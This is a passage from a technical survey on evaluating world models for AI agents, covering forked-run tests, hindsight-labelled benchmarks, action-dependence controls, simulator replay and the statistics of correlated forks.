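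Matching similar points instead of restoring one has several drawbacks. In the parallel construction, the two attempts have separate histories, and a typical engineering fork comes after 35 steps. By then the agent may have read different files or made different edits in the two attempts, but the question includes only the history of the attempt that passed. In 13 of the 124 parallel engineering questions, different models made the two attempts, so the agent changed along with the decision. Each direction also has only one outcome, which makes a noise ceiling impossible to estimate.

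For detours, the agent tried the better direction only after the first one had failed, and it may have needed what it learned from that failure. The label is correct only if the same direction would also have worked from the fork. One could check this by restoring the run at the original fork and starting the successful direction there, with the failure removed from the agent's context.

### Labels written with hindsight

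Taste-Bench ran no branches to test which decision explains an outcome, so it relies on a language model to identify that decision. GPT-5.6 Sol did this with access to the complete attempts and their results. A model with that information can find a plausible turning point in almost any pair of runs, even if the failing run was unlucky or included an unrelated mistake later. GPT-5.6 Sol was instructed to reject such cases, and it rejected most candidates.

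Hindsight can also influence the wording of the options. When Pan and colleagues showed four other models the two options without the history, the models picked the labelled direction on 76% to 86% of the proposed parallel engineering questions. Either the better choice was usually obvious to an engineer, or the descriptions revealed it. The researchers removed every question that all four models got right, and the models scored 35% to 64% on the released questions.

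This filter also makes the remaining questions less typical of an agent's decisions, because it removes forks where the sensible-looking option won and keeps those where it lost. Qwen3.6-27B was right in 42.7% of single presentations on the engineering questions, below the 50% expected from guessing. The filter may be part of the reason, although answers in the wrong format also counted as errors.

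The same four models then checked the labels against the full record. Their instructions included each branch's grade and asked which option had produced the better outcome, so they could answer many questions from the grade alone. The check still removed 227 of 729 questions, but their agreement doesn't show that the decision caused the result.

Two human reviewers could answer that neither decision was better or that the choice didn't explain the outcome. Of their 200 judgments on 100 questions, 172 expressed a clear preference, and 170 of those matched the label. Pan and colleagues report this as 98.8% agreement, but the matches make up 85% of all judgments. Agreement may be higher on the released questions, because the filters had rejected 30 of the 100 reviewed.

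Wrong labels can lower or raise a predictor's score. If 10% of labels were wrong at random, a perfect predictor would score 90%, and one that was right 70% of the time would score 66%. Errors that the predictor shares with the labelling model raise its score. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the questions and also scored highest on them, so its lead of 0.2 points over GPT-5.5 is poor evidence that it judges decisions better.

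Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Editing World Model*, rely more heavily on hindsight. A language model reads a complete successful run and labels each step as critical, exploratory or noisy. Noisy steps are those that contributed little or led the wrong way. The predictor has to predict this label before the step is executed. On 3,000 such decisions, the model that Sun and colleagues trained got a macro-F1 (the average of its F1 scores for the three labels) of 70.5%. The best of the other models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, got 59.9%.

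Nobody removed a "noisy" step and reran the task to see whether the agent did as well without it. The labels also come only from successful runs, so they can't show which steps cause failure. The trained model learned from labels of the same kind, so some of its 10.6-point advantage may come from matching how the annotating model applies the three categories.

An evaluator could measure these errors on a sample of questions. For the engineering questions in Taste-Bench, the evaluator would restore the software project and the agent's context to their state at the fork, run both directions several times with the same agent, and count how often the labelled direction has the higher success rate.

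## Checking that predictions depend on the action

A predictor can score well on a log without using the action, and forks can reveal this. Branches from the same fork share their history, so a predictor that doesn't use the action must make the same prediction for all of them. That prediction can't be right for every branch if the branches end differently.

Wu and colleagues use a linear model to prove that a log may contain little information about the effects of actions. In a one-dimensional version, the result of an action is y = us + ba, where s is the state, a is the action, and u and b are unknown. If the agent always chooses a = −s, every logged result equals (u − b)s. Then u = 3 and b = 1 fit the log as well as u = 5 and b = 3, since both pairs give y = 2s. But if the agent chooses a = 0 in state s = 1, the first pair gives y = 3 and the second gives y = 5.

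More runs of the same kind don't help estimate b, because the log's information about b grows with the number of steps times the variance of the agent's departures from its usual rule, and here that variance is zero. We can estimate b by restoring one state and trying two different actions from it. Subtracting the results cancels the state's contribution and leaves y(a) − y(a′) = b(a − a′).

### Four controls

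An evaluator with forked runs can check a predictor in several ways:

1. Hide the action and score the predictor again. If the score doesn't fall, it didn't depend on the action. A model trained with actions may behave oddly without one, so a separate model trained without them is a fairer comparison.
2. Swap actions between branches. The predictor receives the action from branch B, and the evaluator scores its prediction against the result of branch A. The score should fall.
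3. Compare with the copy baseline, which gives every branch the same answer and so shows how much of the score requires no knowledge of actions.
4. Match each prediction against the results of all the branches, and check that it is closest to its own.

In the database example, the true success rates are 80% for A, 40% for B and 60% for C. Swapping actions has no effect on a predictor that forecasts 60% every time. A predictor that forecasts 40% for A and 80% for B responds to the action, but swapping A and B makes its forecasts more accurate. The evaluator therefore has to check the score as well as whether the output changes.

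A predictor can fail the matching test even if it correctly predicts the differences between actions. If its forecasts for A, B and C are all 30 points too low, it predicts 50%, 10% and 30% when the actual results are 80%, 40% and 60%. The forecast for A is then closer to the results of B and C than to A's own. Scoring the predicted differences between branches avoids this problem.

### The CEO-Bench branch study

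Wang and colleagues used matching on their 60 forked companies, as follows:

1. A separate run of the simulator produces the companies, so none of them appear in the training data or the ordinary tests.
2. Each company has the three branches described earlier: aggressive growth, cost cutting and no special instruction. The researchers built the set so that every company's outcomes had diverged by week 10, and dropped an earlier set in which far fewer had. The results therefore describe choices that matter, not typical weeks.
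3. The predictor forecasts one branch's state after 1, 3, 7 and 10 weeks, given that branch's actions up to then.
4. The evaluator compares the prediction with the real state in all three branches, using the same four-figure score as in the horizon tests.

A prediction gets a three-way win if it is at least as close to its own branch's outcome as to each of the other two. Guessing should win a third of the time, but every model won 57% to 65% of the time, including one that gave all three branches the same forecast. Win rates were this high because branches often end alike. For example, if a company ends up with the same figures whether it cuts costs or carries on, but uses up its cash if it pursues growth, a single forecast near the shared figures wins for two of the three branches. For the model that gave one forecast, ties must explain the whole excess over a third, since without a tie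 that forecast can be closest to only one outcome.

Wang and colleagues correct for this by subtracting what a forecaster with no information about the actions achieves:

margin = score against own branch − average score against the other two branches

adjusted margin = margin − margin of Chronos-2 on the same branch

Chronos-2 is a general program for forecasting time series. One company, with $811,000 in cash at the fork, shows how the formula works. To keep the arithmetic short, the scores here use only cash, on a scale from 0 to 1:

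| After ten weeks | No instruction | Aggressive growth | Cost cutting |
|---|---|---|---|
| True cash | $806,608 | $250,289 | $807,803 |
| Forecast by the researchers' model | $805,080 | $595,300 | $806,103 |
| Forecast by Chronos-2 | $849,645 | $849,645 | $849,645 |
| Model's margin | 0.500 | −0.737 | 0.498 |
| Chronos-2's margin | 0.473 | −0.947 | 0.475 |
| Adjusted margin | 0.027 | 0.210 | 0.023 |

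In the growth branch, the model's forecast error is larger than the true amount, so its score against its own branch is 0. Its scores against the other two branches average 0.737, which gives a margin of −0.737. Chronos-2 also scores 0 against the true outcome, but its forecast is even closer to the outcomes of the other two branches, so the model's adjusted margin is 0.210. The adjusted margin is positive because the model predicted that growth would use up cash, although it underestimated how much.

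The other two adjusted margins are positive mostly because the model was more accurate than Chronos-2. A forecaster that ignored the actions and always answered $806,000 would get adjusted margins of 0.028, −0.051 and 0.023. These average zero, as they must for any forecaster that gives every branch the same answer, but their median is 0.023. Wang and colleagues report medians, so a positive result may partly reflect accuracy on the most common outcome, and a negative result may reflect inaccuracy on it.

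The table shows the median across companies for weeks 7 and 10. The last four rows are successive training stages of the researchers' own model, which predicts by listing edits to the state:

| Predictor | Adjusted margin | p-value (sign test) |
|---|---|---|
| Recursive, from the history | −0.040 | < 0.001 |
| Direct, from the history | −0.036 | < 0.001 |
| Chronos-2, further trained and given the actions | 0.000 | 0.690 |
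| Edits, after imitating GPT-5.2 | 0.000 | 0.711 |
| … then rewarded for the final prediction | 0.000 | 0.845 |
| … and for improving on a prediction from the history | 0.000 | 0.265 |
| … and for accurate intermediate states | 0.024 | < 0.001 |

A second test avoids the problem with medians. Wang and colleagues gave each model the actions from a different branch and measured how much its score fell, averaging over each company. The score of a predictor that ignores actions would not fall at all. The full model's score fell by 0.0056, or about half a point out of 100, with p-values of 0.00007 and 0.0012 on two significance tests. A baseline and an earlier training stage showed no reliable fall. This is good evidence that the full model responds to actions, but the response is small.

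Some differences between branches may be unpredictable. In the example, the company's three branches had the same actions in the first week, but the growth branch ended the week with about $48,000 less than the others. Either chance or something missing from the listed actions caused that gap.

### Matching predicted web pages

*Discriminative World Models for Web Agents* (2026) uses matching both to test a predictor and to train it. The predictor receives a web page, the task, the history and an action, and describes the page that will follow. A second language model, the judge, then picks which of two real pages fits the description. One page resulted from that action and the other from a different action taken on the same starting page. The judge doesn't receive the action, the task or the starting page, so the description must contain whatever distinguishes the two results. In training,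 the predictor gets a reward each time the judge picks correctly.

The researchers merged identical pages in 2,839 logged runs, without restoring any of the runs. A page where different runs had taken different actions became a fork, which gave 7,730 forks and 30,920 pairs of results. The method takes few resources, but two pages can look identical while the server holds different data for them, such as the contents of a shopping basket. In that case, the action isn't the only difference between the branches.

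Guessing would be right half the time on held-out pairs:

| Predictor | Correct matches |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, prompted | 49.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, prompted | 62.9% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained to write out the next page | 47.8% |
| WebWorld-8B, which also writes out the next page | 70.2% |
| WebDreamer-7B, which writes a summary | 74.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained by matching | 80.8% |

The third and last rows use the same starting model and the same data, so the training method made a large difference. Writing out pages can't alone explain the 47.8%, because WebWorld does that too and did much better after training on over a million runs. Some of the matching-trained model's advantage may be specific to the judge used in training. It led WebDreamer by 6.3 points with that judge, but by 4.4 and 3.2 points with two others.

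A description can also pass the test by restating the action. For a click on a link called "Files", the trained model wrote that the page would show the files section "as the 'Files' link was clicked". The judge would often be able to identify the right page from that restatement, even if the predictor knew nothing about the site. An evaluator could measure this by giving the judge only the action and counting how often it picks the right page.

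Descriptions of each action's predicted result helped an agent choose between actions. GPT-4o proposed five actions at each step and picked one. It completed 21.8% of the tasks in WebArena-Lite, a set of web tasks, without the descriptions and 28.5% with them.

### Training on two actions from one state

Fork-JEPA, the model by Wu and colleagues, learns from measured differences between branches and needs no judge. JEPA stands for joint-embedding predictive architecture, a design that encodes each image as a list of numbers and predicts the next list instead of the next image. Most of the training uses logged steps. For 1,000 or 2,000 forks per task, about 0.5% of the data, the researchers also restored the simulator and executed both the logged action a and a random alternative a′. The training penalises

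‖(ĥₐ − ĥₐ′) − (hₐ − hₐ′)‖²

where hₐ is the encoded real outcome of action a and ĥₐ is the prediction. An error common to both predictions cancels, so the penalty concerns only the effect of changing the action.

A model that learns only the difference between two actions' outcomes can still choose the wrong action. Suppose the goal is at 0 and the two actions lead to 0 and 1. A model that predicts −1 and 0 has the difference right but would choose the second action, which leads to 1. Training on logged outcomes guards against errors shared by both predictions. Another component, lookback, trains the model to reconstruct the previous state from the next state and the action.

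The table compares Fork-JEPA with LeWM, the model it builds on. In the third task, Cube, a simulated robot arm moves a cube. The first two measures are shares of variance explained, averaged over predictions one to five action blocks ahead.

| | TwoRoom | Push-T | Cube |
|---|---|---|---|
| State: LeWM → Fork-JEPA | 0.91 → 0.98 | 0.48 → 0.58 | 0.13 → 0.27 |
| Action effect: LeWM → Fork-JEPA | −0.10 → 0.69 | 0.08 → 0.30 | 0.00 → 0.06 |
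| Action effect, predicted from the action alone | 0.80 | 0.35 | 0.21 |
| Tasks completed: LeWM → Fork-JEPA | 86% → 100% | 92% → 94% | 66% → 80% |

In TwoRoom, LeWM predicted the state well but predicted the action's effect less accurately than a constant guess. An evaluator can detect this failure with forks but not with ordinary accuracy.

The third row comes from a simple formula that uses the difference between the two actions and ignores the state. Its average was better than Fork-JEPA's on all three tasks. A predictor can therefore pass a test of dependence on the action without using the state, so an evaluator needs this action-only baseline alongside the copy baseline. Forks are most informative where the same action has different effects in different states. In open parts of TwoRoom, the action-only formula had a median error of 0.011, compared with 0.026 for Fork-JEPA. Beside walls,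 where a push may have no effect, its error was 0.48, compared with 0.14 for Fork-JEPA.

Task completion is a poor measure of what the forks contributed. In TwoRoom, it reached 100% with lookback and no forks, but only 88% with forks and no lookback. The benefit of forks was clearer in the artificial world with four hidden zones, where adding forks alone raised success on routes between zones from 35% to 48%, while adding 60% more logged data raised it only to 38%. The model learned from forks only about the kinds of change they contained. When the forks varied the action in only some directions, the action-effect score was 0.64 along those directions and 0.10 along the rest.

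### When other people act too

In many environments, the outcome also depends on what others do at the same time. Ni, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds*, study this in two settings. Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players write orders in secret and fixed rules then resolve all the orders together. Polymarket is a market where people bet on future events and prices move as they trade. The predictor receives either everyone's actions or only those of one player or trader, the agent. In the second case, its task has two parts:

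p(o | h, a) = Σ p(a⁻ | h, a) p(o | h, a, a⁻)

Here a⁻ is the others' actions, and the sum is over all the actions they might take. The first factor describes how people behave, and the second how the world responds. The table gives the share of correct predictions. A correct prediction matches the entire next board in Diplomacy, or whether the price rises, falls or stays the same over an hour in Polymarket.

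| Predictor | Diplomacy: all actions → agent's only | Polymarket: all actions → agent's only |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned | 65.1% → 20.8% | 65.5% → 60.2% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, fine-tuned | 59.7% → 20.1% | 66.1% → 59.9% |
| GPT-6-Sol, prompted | 40.5% → 7.5% | 54.6% → 48.5% |
| GPT-6-Luna, prompted | 29.1% → 6.7% | 43.0% → 46.1% |
| Baseline: every known order succeeds | 51.1% → 7.7% | – |
| Baseline: LightGBM, a conventional statistical model | – | 68.8% → 61.4% |
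| Baseline: no change | 1.7% | 17.8% |

Hiding the other participants' actions reduced accuracy most where those actions determined the outcome. In Diplomacy's movement phases, where players' orders conflict, Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell from 30.8% to 1.8%. In Polymarket, including the other traders' orders raised Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy by about 22 percentage points when the agent was idle, but by only about one point when the agent placed a large order.

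More training data helped Qwen3-1.7B work out the Diplomacy board from a full set of orders, but did little to help it predict the other players' orders. With 320,000 training examples instead of 20,000, it reached 88.4% when given all the orders, but only 25.4% when given just the agent's. Longer histories and the players' negotiation messages also made little difference. However, because orders are secret, no model can reach 100% from the agent's orders alone. When DipNet, a program trained to imitate human players, predicted the others' orders and the rules engine worked out the board, the board was right 24.7% of the time. With the larger training set, Qwen3-1.7B may be close to the noise ceiling, which the study doesn't measure.

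#### Actions never taken

Diplomacy's rules engine can also compute what would have happened under different orders. Ni and colleagues chose two players in each of 504 movement phases and tried four alternatives for each player: random legal orders, orders sampled by how common they are, the recorded orders with one unit's order changed, and orders for every unit to stay put. A fifth set repeated the recorded orders as a control. The engine kept the other players' orders fixed, so the branches are strict counterfactuals.

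The models predicted the board under both the recorded and the alternative orders, and the researchers compared the predicted difference between the two boards with the true difference. F1 measures accuracy when the two boards differed. The false-change rate is how often a model predicted a difference when they were identical.

| Predictor | F1: all actions | F1: agent's only | False changes: all actions | False changes: agent's only |
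|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 77.3% | 44.3% | 29.4% | 59.6% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 73.0% | 44.0% | 33.1% | 51.5% |
| GPT-6-Sol | 57.9% | 56.5% | 83.3% | 40.4% |
| GPT-6-Luna | 30.1% | 47.7% | 89.7% | 45.9% |

Every model's predictions depended on the action. When the board changed, no model predicted "no difference" in more than 6% of cases. The more common error was to predict differences that the action didn't cause. A model that isn't given the other players' orders may in effect use one set of orders to predict the outcome of the agent's original action and another set for the alternative. The predicted difference then combines the effect of the agent's choice with the effect of a change in the other players' orders that didn't happen.

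The GPT-6 models were also inconsistent. Given the same prompt several times, GPT-6-Sol predicted the same changes every time in only 3 of 17 cases, and GPT-6-Luna in 2. The fine-tuned models did so in all 17. An evaluator should therefore submit the same action more than once to measure how much a model's predictions vary when the prompt is identical.

Polymarket has no engine, so Ni and colleagues reversed or removed the agent's orders and compared the predicted response with the average response in past trades. When they reversed the orders, GPT-6-Luna's prediction moved in the expected direction 93.6% of the time and GPT-6-Sol's 84.1%. The fine-tuned models' predictions did so about 52% of the time and often showed little or no response, although these models were much more accurate on the log. This comparison is weaker than the one in Diplomacy because past prices may have moved for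 reasons other than the trades.

#### Planning in Diplomacy

In a test of planning, DipNet played all seven countries for ten phases. The agent succeeded if it ended with at least as many supply centres, the locations that players compete for, as it had at the start. In the real engine, it succeeded in 65.0% of 500 games. When DipNet instead chose the agent's orders inside Qwen3-8B's predicted world, with the other players' orders hidden from the model, the agent appeared to succeed in 82.8% of games, but it succeeded in only 42.2% when those orders were replayed in the engine. When the model received everyone's orders, the agent appeared to succeed in 55.6% of games and succeeded in 50.6% on replay. Replay is a demanding test because the agent can't adjust its orders when the real game departs from the predicted one.

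Ni and colleagues also let the agent propose several sets of orders and pick the one with the best predicted board. When Qwen3-1.7B, trained on 320,000 examples, was given everyone's orders, using its predictions to choose among ten options worked nearly as well as using the engine. When it was given only the agent's orders, its predictions brought almost no benefit. Adding options raised the predicted gain but not the real gain, because the model is more likely to overrate at least one option when there are more of them.

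The predicted games were still useful for training. A new agent trained on 1,000 real games succeeded in 47.5% of its test games. Adding 1,000 games generated by the model raised this to 53.5%, about as much as adding 1,000 more real games (54.0%). Each agent was tested on only 200 games, so differences of a few points could be chance.

### Forks from one run are not independent

Forks from the same run share a task, an agent and often the same earlier mistakes, so their results tend to be alike. If each run supplies m forks and r is the correlation between the scores of two forks from one run, the variance of the average score is larger than for independent forks by the design effect:

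1 + (m − 1)r

Dividing the number of forks by the design effect gives the number of independent forks that would be equally informative. For r = 0.3:

| Runs | Forks per run | Total forks | Design effect | Equivalent independent forks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 1.0 | 100 |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 3.7 | 270 |
| 100 | 50 | 5,000 | 15.7 | 318 |
| 500 | 2 | 1,000 | 1.3 | 769 |

Suppose a predictor picks the better branch in 54% of 1,000 comparisons, ten from each of 100 runs. If the comparisons were independent, the standard error would be 1.6 points, and 54% would be 2.5 standard errors above the 50% expected from guessing. If comparisons from the same run have a correlation of r = 0.3, the standard error is 3.0 points and the result is only 1.3 standard errors above 50%, which could easily be chance.

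When the evaluator averages raw scores, scores from the same run may be strongly correlated because the whole task is easy or hard. Differences between branches of the same fork are usually less correlated, since the shared difficulty cancels out. If several runs attempt the same task, the evaluator should group the forks by task, because those runs may also be similar.

Because comparisons from the same company aren't independent, Wang and colleagues reduced each company's six comparisons (three branches at two horizons) to one median and tested the 60 medians. They also ran a permutation test to estimate how often chance alone would produce a result as large. The test randomly reversed the signs of companies' results 10,000 times, always reversing all of a company's results together to keep them linked. Grouping results by company doesn't always weaken a finding. The full model's p-value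 was 0.012 when the test treated all 360 comparisons as independent and below 0.001 with one value per company, perhaps because taking medians removed some noise.

Ni and colleagues grouped their 5,040 Diplomacy evaluations by game phase, because each phase supplied ten of them. Revealing the other players' orders raised the fine-tuned models' F1 by 29 and 33 points, with standard errors of about one point, so these gains are far too large to be chance.

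An evaluator who needs more precision should usually log more runs rather than add forks to existing ones. With 100 runs and r = 0.3, even an unlimited number of forks can't provide more information than 333 independent forks would.

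## Whether better prediction goes with better decisions

An agent can use a predictor to compare actions before taking one. How much this helps depends on which errors the predictor makes, as well as how large they are. Suppose two predictors forecast the chance of success for each action in the database example, and both are off by 15 points every time:

| | A | B | C | Action with the highest value | Its true success rate |
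|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 80% | 40% | 60% | A | 80% |
| Predictor 1 | 65% | 25% | 45% | A | 80% |
| Predictor 2 | 65% | 55% | 75% | C | 60% |

Both predictors have a Brier loss of 0.236, but an agent that follows Predictor 2 will choose C and give up 20 points. This difference between the best available result and the result of the chosen action is the agent's regret. Comparing rankings within the fork would reveal the problem, because Predictor 2 puts A and C in the wrong order.

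### Why an accurate predictor may not help

Most measures of state prediction count every detail, including details that no decision depends on. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) gives an artificial example where this leads to the wrong choice every time. Two candidates each produce eleven bits, of which one records success and ten are irrelevant. Candidate 1 succeeds 80% of the time, and each of its irrelevant bits equals 1 in 10% of cases. Candidate 2 succeeds 30% of the time, and each of its irrelevant bits equals 1 in 90% of cases. The model can use only one rate per candidate for all eleven bits, so the best fit is

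Candidate 1: (0.8 + 10 × 0.1)/11 ≈ 0.16

Candidate 2: (0.3 + 10 × 0.9)/11 ≈ 0.85

An agent that relies on this model always picks Candidate 2 and loses 50 points as a result. If the same model were fitted to the success bit alone, the agent would pick Candidate 1. The example depends on the model being too simple to give success its own rate, but the paper also cites a practical case in which WMA, a web agent, completed fewer tasks when its model predicted the whole next page than when it had no predictions.

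*Not All Errors Matter* (2026) proposes counting only errors in the variables that decisions depend on, such as the position of a key that opens a door. Some of those variables matter only rarely. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026) studies game simulators that language models write as programs. Such a program can pass a check on sampled moves and still lose games, because a mistake in a rarely used rule barely changes the average. Lambert and colleagues showed in 2020 that a model with lower prediction error can lead to worse control, as *One-Step Prediction Fidelity Is a Poor Proxy for Planning Performance* (2026) recounts. Reinforcement learning researchers call this general problem objective mismatch.

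A planner can also seek out a model's mistakes, because the action with the highest forecast is often one that the model overrates. Suppose ten actions each succeed 50% of the time, and the forecasts are right on average but have random errors with a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest of the ten forecasts will average about 65%, and the highest of a hundred would average about 75%, but the chosen action still succeeds only half the time. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Should World Models Be Evaluated?*, measure this with the exploitability gap:

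exploitability gap = predicted return of the policy chosen using the model − its real return

In the Diplomacy planning test described earlier, the gap was about 41 points when the model didn't see the other players' orders.

Finally, an agent may not act on a forecast. *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* (Che, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to heat an apple. It reasoned that the microwave wouldn't work, used it anyway, and completed the task. Ignoring the forecast helped because the forecast was wrong, but an agent that routinely ignores its forecasts can't benefit from good ones.

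### The L0 to L7 ladder

Yu and colleagues arrange tests of world models on a ladder, according to how directly each test bears on decisions. They wrote it for robots and other systems that act physically, but most of it also applies to software agents:

| Level | Question | Example of a test |
|---|---|---|
| L0: visual plausibility | Does the output look realistic? | People rate generated videos |
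| L1: logged-future prediction | Does it match held-out recordings? | AgentWorldBench |
| L2: semantic alignment | Does it fit the instruction and the scene? | A model checks whether a video shows the requested task |
| L3: physical plausibility | Does it obey physics and geometry? | A check that objects don't vanish |
| L4: action controllability | Does changing the action change the prediction correctly? | State prediction on several branches |
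| L5: outcome fidelity | Does it predict reward and success? | Outcome prediction on several branches |
| L6: policy evaluation | Does it rank policies correctly? | Predicted and real success rates of several agents |
| L7: planning utility | Does using it improve decisions? | An agent's success with and without predictions |

Forked tests are mainly L4 and L5 tests. In the database example, predicting which fields each action changes is an L4 test, and forecasting the three success rates is an L5 test. An evaluator could test at L6 by running several continuation policies from each fork and checking whether the predictor ranks them correctly. A forked test reaches L7 only if an agent uses the predictions to choose.

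The levels are not strict prerequisites for one another. For example, a model that never generates images may still be useful for planning. L7 gives the most direct evidence, but the result also depends on the planner, the reward model and the rest of the system, so a failure doesn't show which part caused it. Yu and colleagues therefore suggest using L4, L5 and L6 as gates, so that a model that fails any of them gets an overall score of zero, however realistic its videos look. They accept that a lower-level score can stand in for a higher one if evidence from the same domain shows that the two are correlated.

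### Acting on predicted images

Reka's *WorldModelGym*, a benchmark from an AI company, measures how much of an agent's performance survives when predictions replace its perception. The procedure is:

1. A trained policy acts in the real environment and sees real images. Its average return is R₁.
2. The same policy tries again but sees only the images that the world model predicts. Each action it chooses runs in both the real environment and the model. Its average return in the real environment is R₂.
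3. The score is the return retention, R₂/R₁.

For example, a policy that earns 500 points with real images and 350 with predicted ones retains 70% of its score. The policy can't learn to work around the model's errors, because its training ended before it received any of the model's predictions.

In an environment with chance events, a model may predict a possible future that does not occur. The benchmark therefore shows the model the real observations at fixed intervals. Shorter intervals make the test easier, so scores are comparable only if the interval is the same.

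The policy also affects the score. A random policy gets the same average reward whatever images it receives, so even a useless model would have a retention of about 100%. Reka avoids this by supplying a competent policy for each of 125 tasks, including 49 Atari games and 50 robot-arm tasks. But a competent policy may still ignore much of the image. An evaluator could check for this with a copy baseline that keeps giving the policy the last real image.

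A different design of Reka's *WorldModelGym* is close to a forked test. The evaluator runs five action sequences from one state in the real environment and records the total reward of each. The world model receives the last eight frames and predicts the rewards, and a fixed rule picks the sequence with the highest prediction. The score is the normalised regret:

(best reward − reward of the chosen sequence) / (best reward − worst reward)

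In one task, a robot arm must press a button, and the five sequences earn 620, 272, 265, 211 and 33 points. A model that picks the second-best sequence has a regret of (620 − 272)/(620 − 33) = 0.59. Reka describes a regret of 1 as no better than random, since the worst sequence consists of random movements. However, the fairer baseline is the average regret from choosing blindly among the five, which is 0.58 on this task.

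A model can pick the right sequence even when its predicted rewards are badly wrong, and Reka reports the error in those predictions separately. Because the evaluator fixes each sequence in advance, the test doesn't cover agents that adjust their actions as events unfold.

### Replaying simulated plans in the real environment

Some learned simulators are accurate enough for an agent to complete a whole task inside them and then repeat its actions in reality. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Word to World*, trained language models as simulators of four text environments, using 40,000 to 70,000 runs by GPT-4o in each. Seven agents then attempted tasks in the real environment and inside the simulator, and the researchers replayed the simulated runs' actions in the real environment. Their consistency ratio is

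success rate when replaying simulated runs / success rate when acting in the real environment

These are the averages for the simulator based on Qwen2.5-7B. TextWorld consists of text adventures:

| Environment | Next observation exactly right | Success in the real environment | Success inside the simulator | Success on replay | Consistency ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 99.9% | 61.5% | 58.2% | 59.2% | 0.96 |
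| ScienceWorld | 98.6% | 45.4% | 42.1% | 41.1% | 0.91 |
| TextWorld | 70.6% | 99.5% | 99.9% | 91.6% | 0.92 |
| WebShop | 79.1% | 30.2% | 21.8% | 20.1% | 0.67 |

In ALFWorld and ScienceWorld, accurate prediction went with usable plans. But WebShop had higher one-step accuracy than TextWorld and a much lower consistency ratio. TextWorld's tasks are easy, and exact match understates accuracy there because different wordings can describe the same state. In WebShop, the simulator has to invent search results, and a plan to buy an invented product fails on replay. When the researchers started the simulation with real search results, GPT-4o's consistency ratio rose from 0.56 to nearly 1.

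A ratio near 1 shows that an agent loses little by working in the simulator, but not that the simulator improves its decisions, because the comparison is with the same agent acting normally. Some individual results are also much worse than the averages. GPT-4o-mini succeeded in every TextWorld task inside the simulator but in only 69.4% on replay.

Weaker agents tended to have lower ratios, probably because they did things that GPT-4o rarely did in the training runs. In ScienceWorld, Li and colleagues compared a simulator trained on 4,000 GPT-4o runs with one trained on 1,000 runs from each of four agents. The ratio for GPT-4o-mini, which was not one of the four, was 0.49 with the first simulator and 0.81 with the second.

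The researchers also tested whether predictions improve a decision directly. In WebShop, buying a product ends the task, so the agent can't undo a wrong purchase. Before each purchase, the agent used the simulator to predict whether the purchase would succeed, and kept shopping if the prediction was no. With up to two checks per task, GPT-4o's success rate rose from 29.4% to 32.4% and GPT-5's from 51.0% to 53.3%. All seven agents improved at every limit tested, but more checks didn't always help. With up to 50 checks, GPT-5 succeeded only 51.5% of the time.

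Some of this gain may come from the extra time to shop rather than from the predictions. An evaluator could separate the two effects by comparing the results with those from a checker that rejects purchases at random, at the same rate.

### Training agents to predict

A predictor can also help during training. Li and colleagues report that agents that learned to predict observations before learning to act did 15% better in ScienceWorld after reinforcement learning. The usual explanation is that the agent has learned how its environment works.

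Che and colleagues tested this explanation by training agents on wrong predictions. Their agent, Qwen2.5-7B, received a history and an action and had to predict the next observation. They compared an untrained model with three trained versions:

- True target: the reward depends on how closely the prediction resembles the real next observation.
- Mismatched target: the reward depends on its resemblance to a real observation from some other step.
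- Coin flip: the reward is random.

The table gives ALFWorld results, with and without a list of valid actions in the prompt. Each pair shows the success rate in a single attempt, then the share of tasks solved at least once in 64 attempts.

| Training | Correct predictions | With action list | Without action list |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8% | 11.5%, 56.2% | 0.02%, 1.1% |
| True target | 57.0% | 37.3%, 83.9% | 9.0%, 52.9% |
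| Mismatched target | 27.3% | 34.6%, 83.2% | 14.5%, 70.8% |
| Coin flip | 52.8% | 30.4%, 87.2% | 14.3%, 74.1% |

With the list, training on true targets raised single-attempt success by 25.8 points. Training on mismatched targets raised it by 23.1 points, although it made the predictions much worse, and training on random rewards raised it by 18.9 points. Learning the right observations therefore explains little of the gain. Without the list, the agent trained on true targets did worst of the three.

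All three kinds of training made the agent act more sensibly in general. With the list, the share of steps on which no action ran fell from 63% to between 14% and 20%, and the agents rarely got stuck in loops. They also considered alternative actions more often. These changes accompany the higher success rates, but the study doesn't establish how random rewards produce them.

The agents trained on true and mismatched targets learned different things about what would happen next, but after reasoning they chose similar actions. At 710 decision points, Che and colleagues measured how strongly each model favoured the true next observation over a wrong one. The relative odds differed between the two models by a geometric average factor of nearly 10,000.

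Results on ScienceWorld were similar, but success in a single attempt stayed below 2% for every version, so differences there mean little. All the text experiments used one small model from 2024. Che and colleagues also mention a study of Rubik's cubes that found the opposite. In that study, the better a model had learned to represent the cube's state, the more it gained from later reinforcement learning. A cube's next state depends entirely on the current state and the move, and a solver can't do much without tracking the state. Household tasks may depend less on precise prediction.

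#### ECHO and the Forth experiments

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a language model learns only from the text it wrote, not from tool outputs such as a compiler's error messages. A method called ECHO also trains the model to predict those outputs. This takes almost no extra computation because the model already processes them. A weight, α, sets how much the predictions count in training.

*True Agents Model the World* (2026), from the AI company Prime Intellect, reports experiments with ECHO. In the main environment, an agent writes programs in Forth, a programming language few models are proficient in. The agent can compile and run its code but can't see the tests that determine its reward, so it has to predict what the code will do on other inputs.

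With α at 0.05, GLM-4.5-Air, a 106-billion-parameter model, began to fail on held-out Forth problems after about 50 training steps. With α at 0.005, it scored higher on these problems for most of the run than a version trained without ECHO, and fewer of its submissions caused errors. It also learned to predict the output of its code tools exceptionally well. But after about 500 steps, its scores on the held-out problems suddenly dropped.

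Prime Intellect offers two explanations, a random crash or overfitting, where a model memorises its training examples. The training set had only 419 problems, so at eight per step the model had seen each nearly ten times. The researchers see the excellent predictions as another sign of overfitting. But a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model showed no sign of overfitting after more than 38 passes over an earlier version of the task. In a web-search environment, held-out scores fell after about one pass, probably because search results are easier to memorise than to work out.

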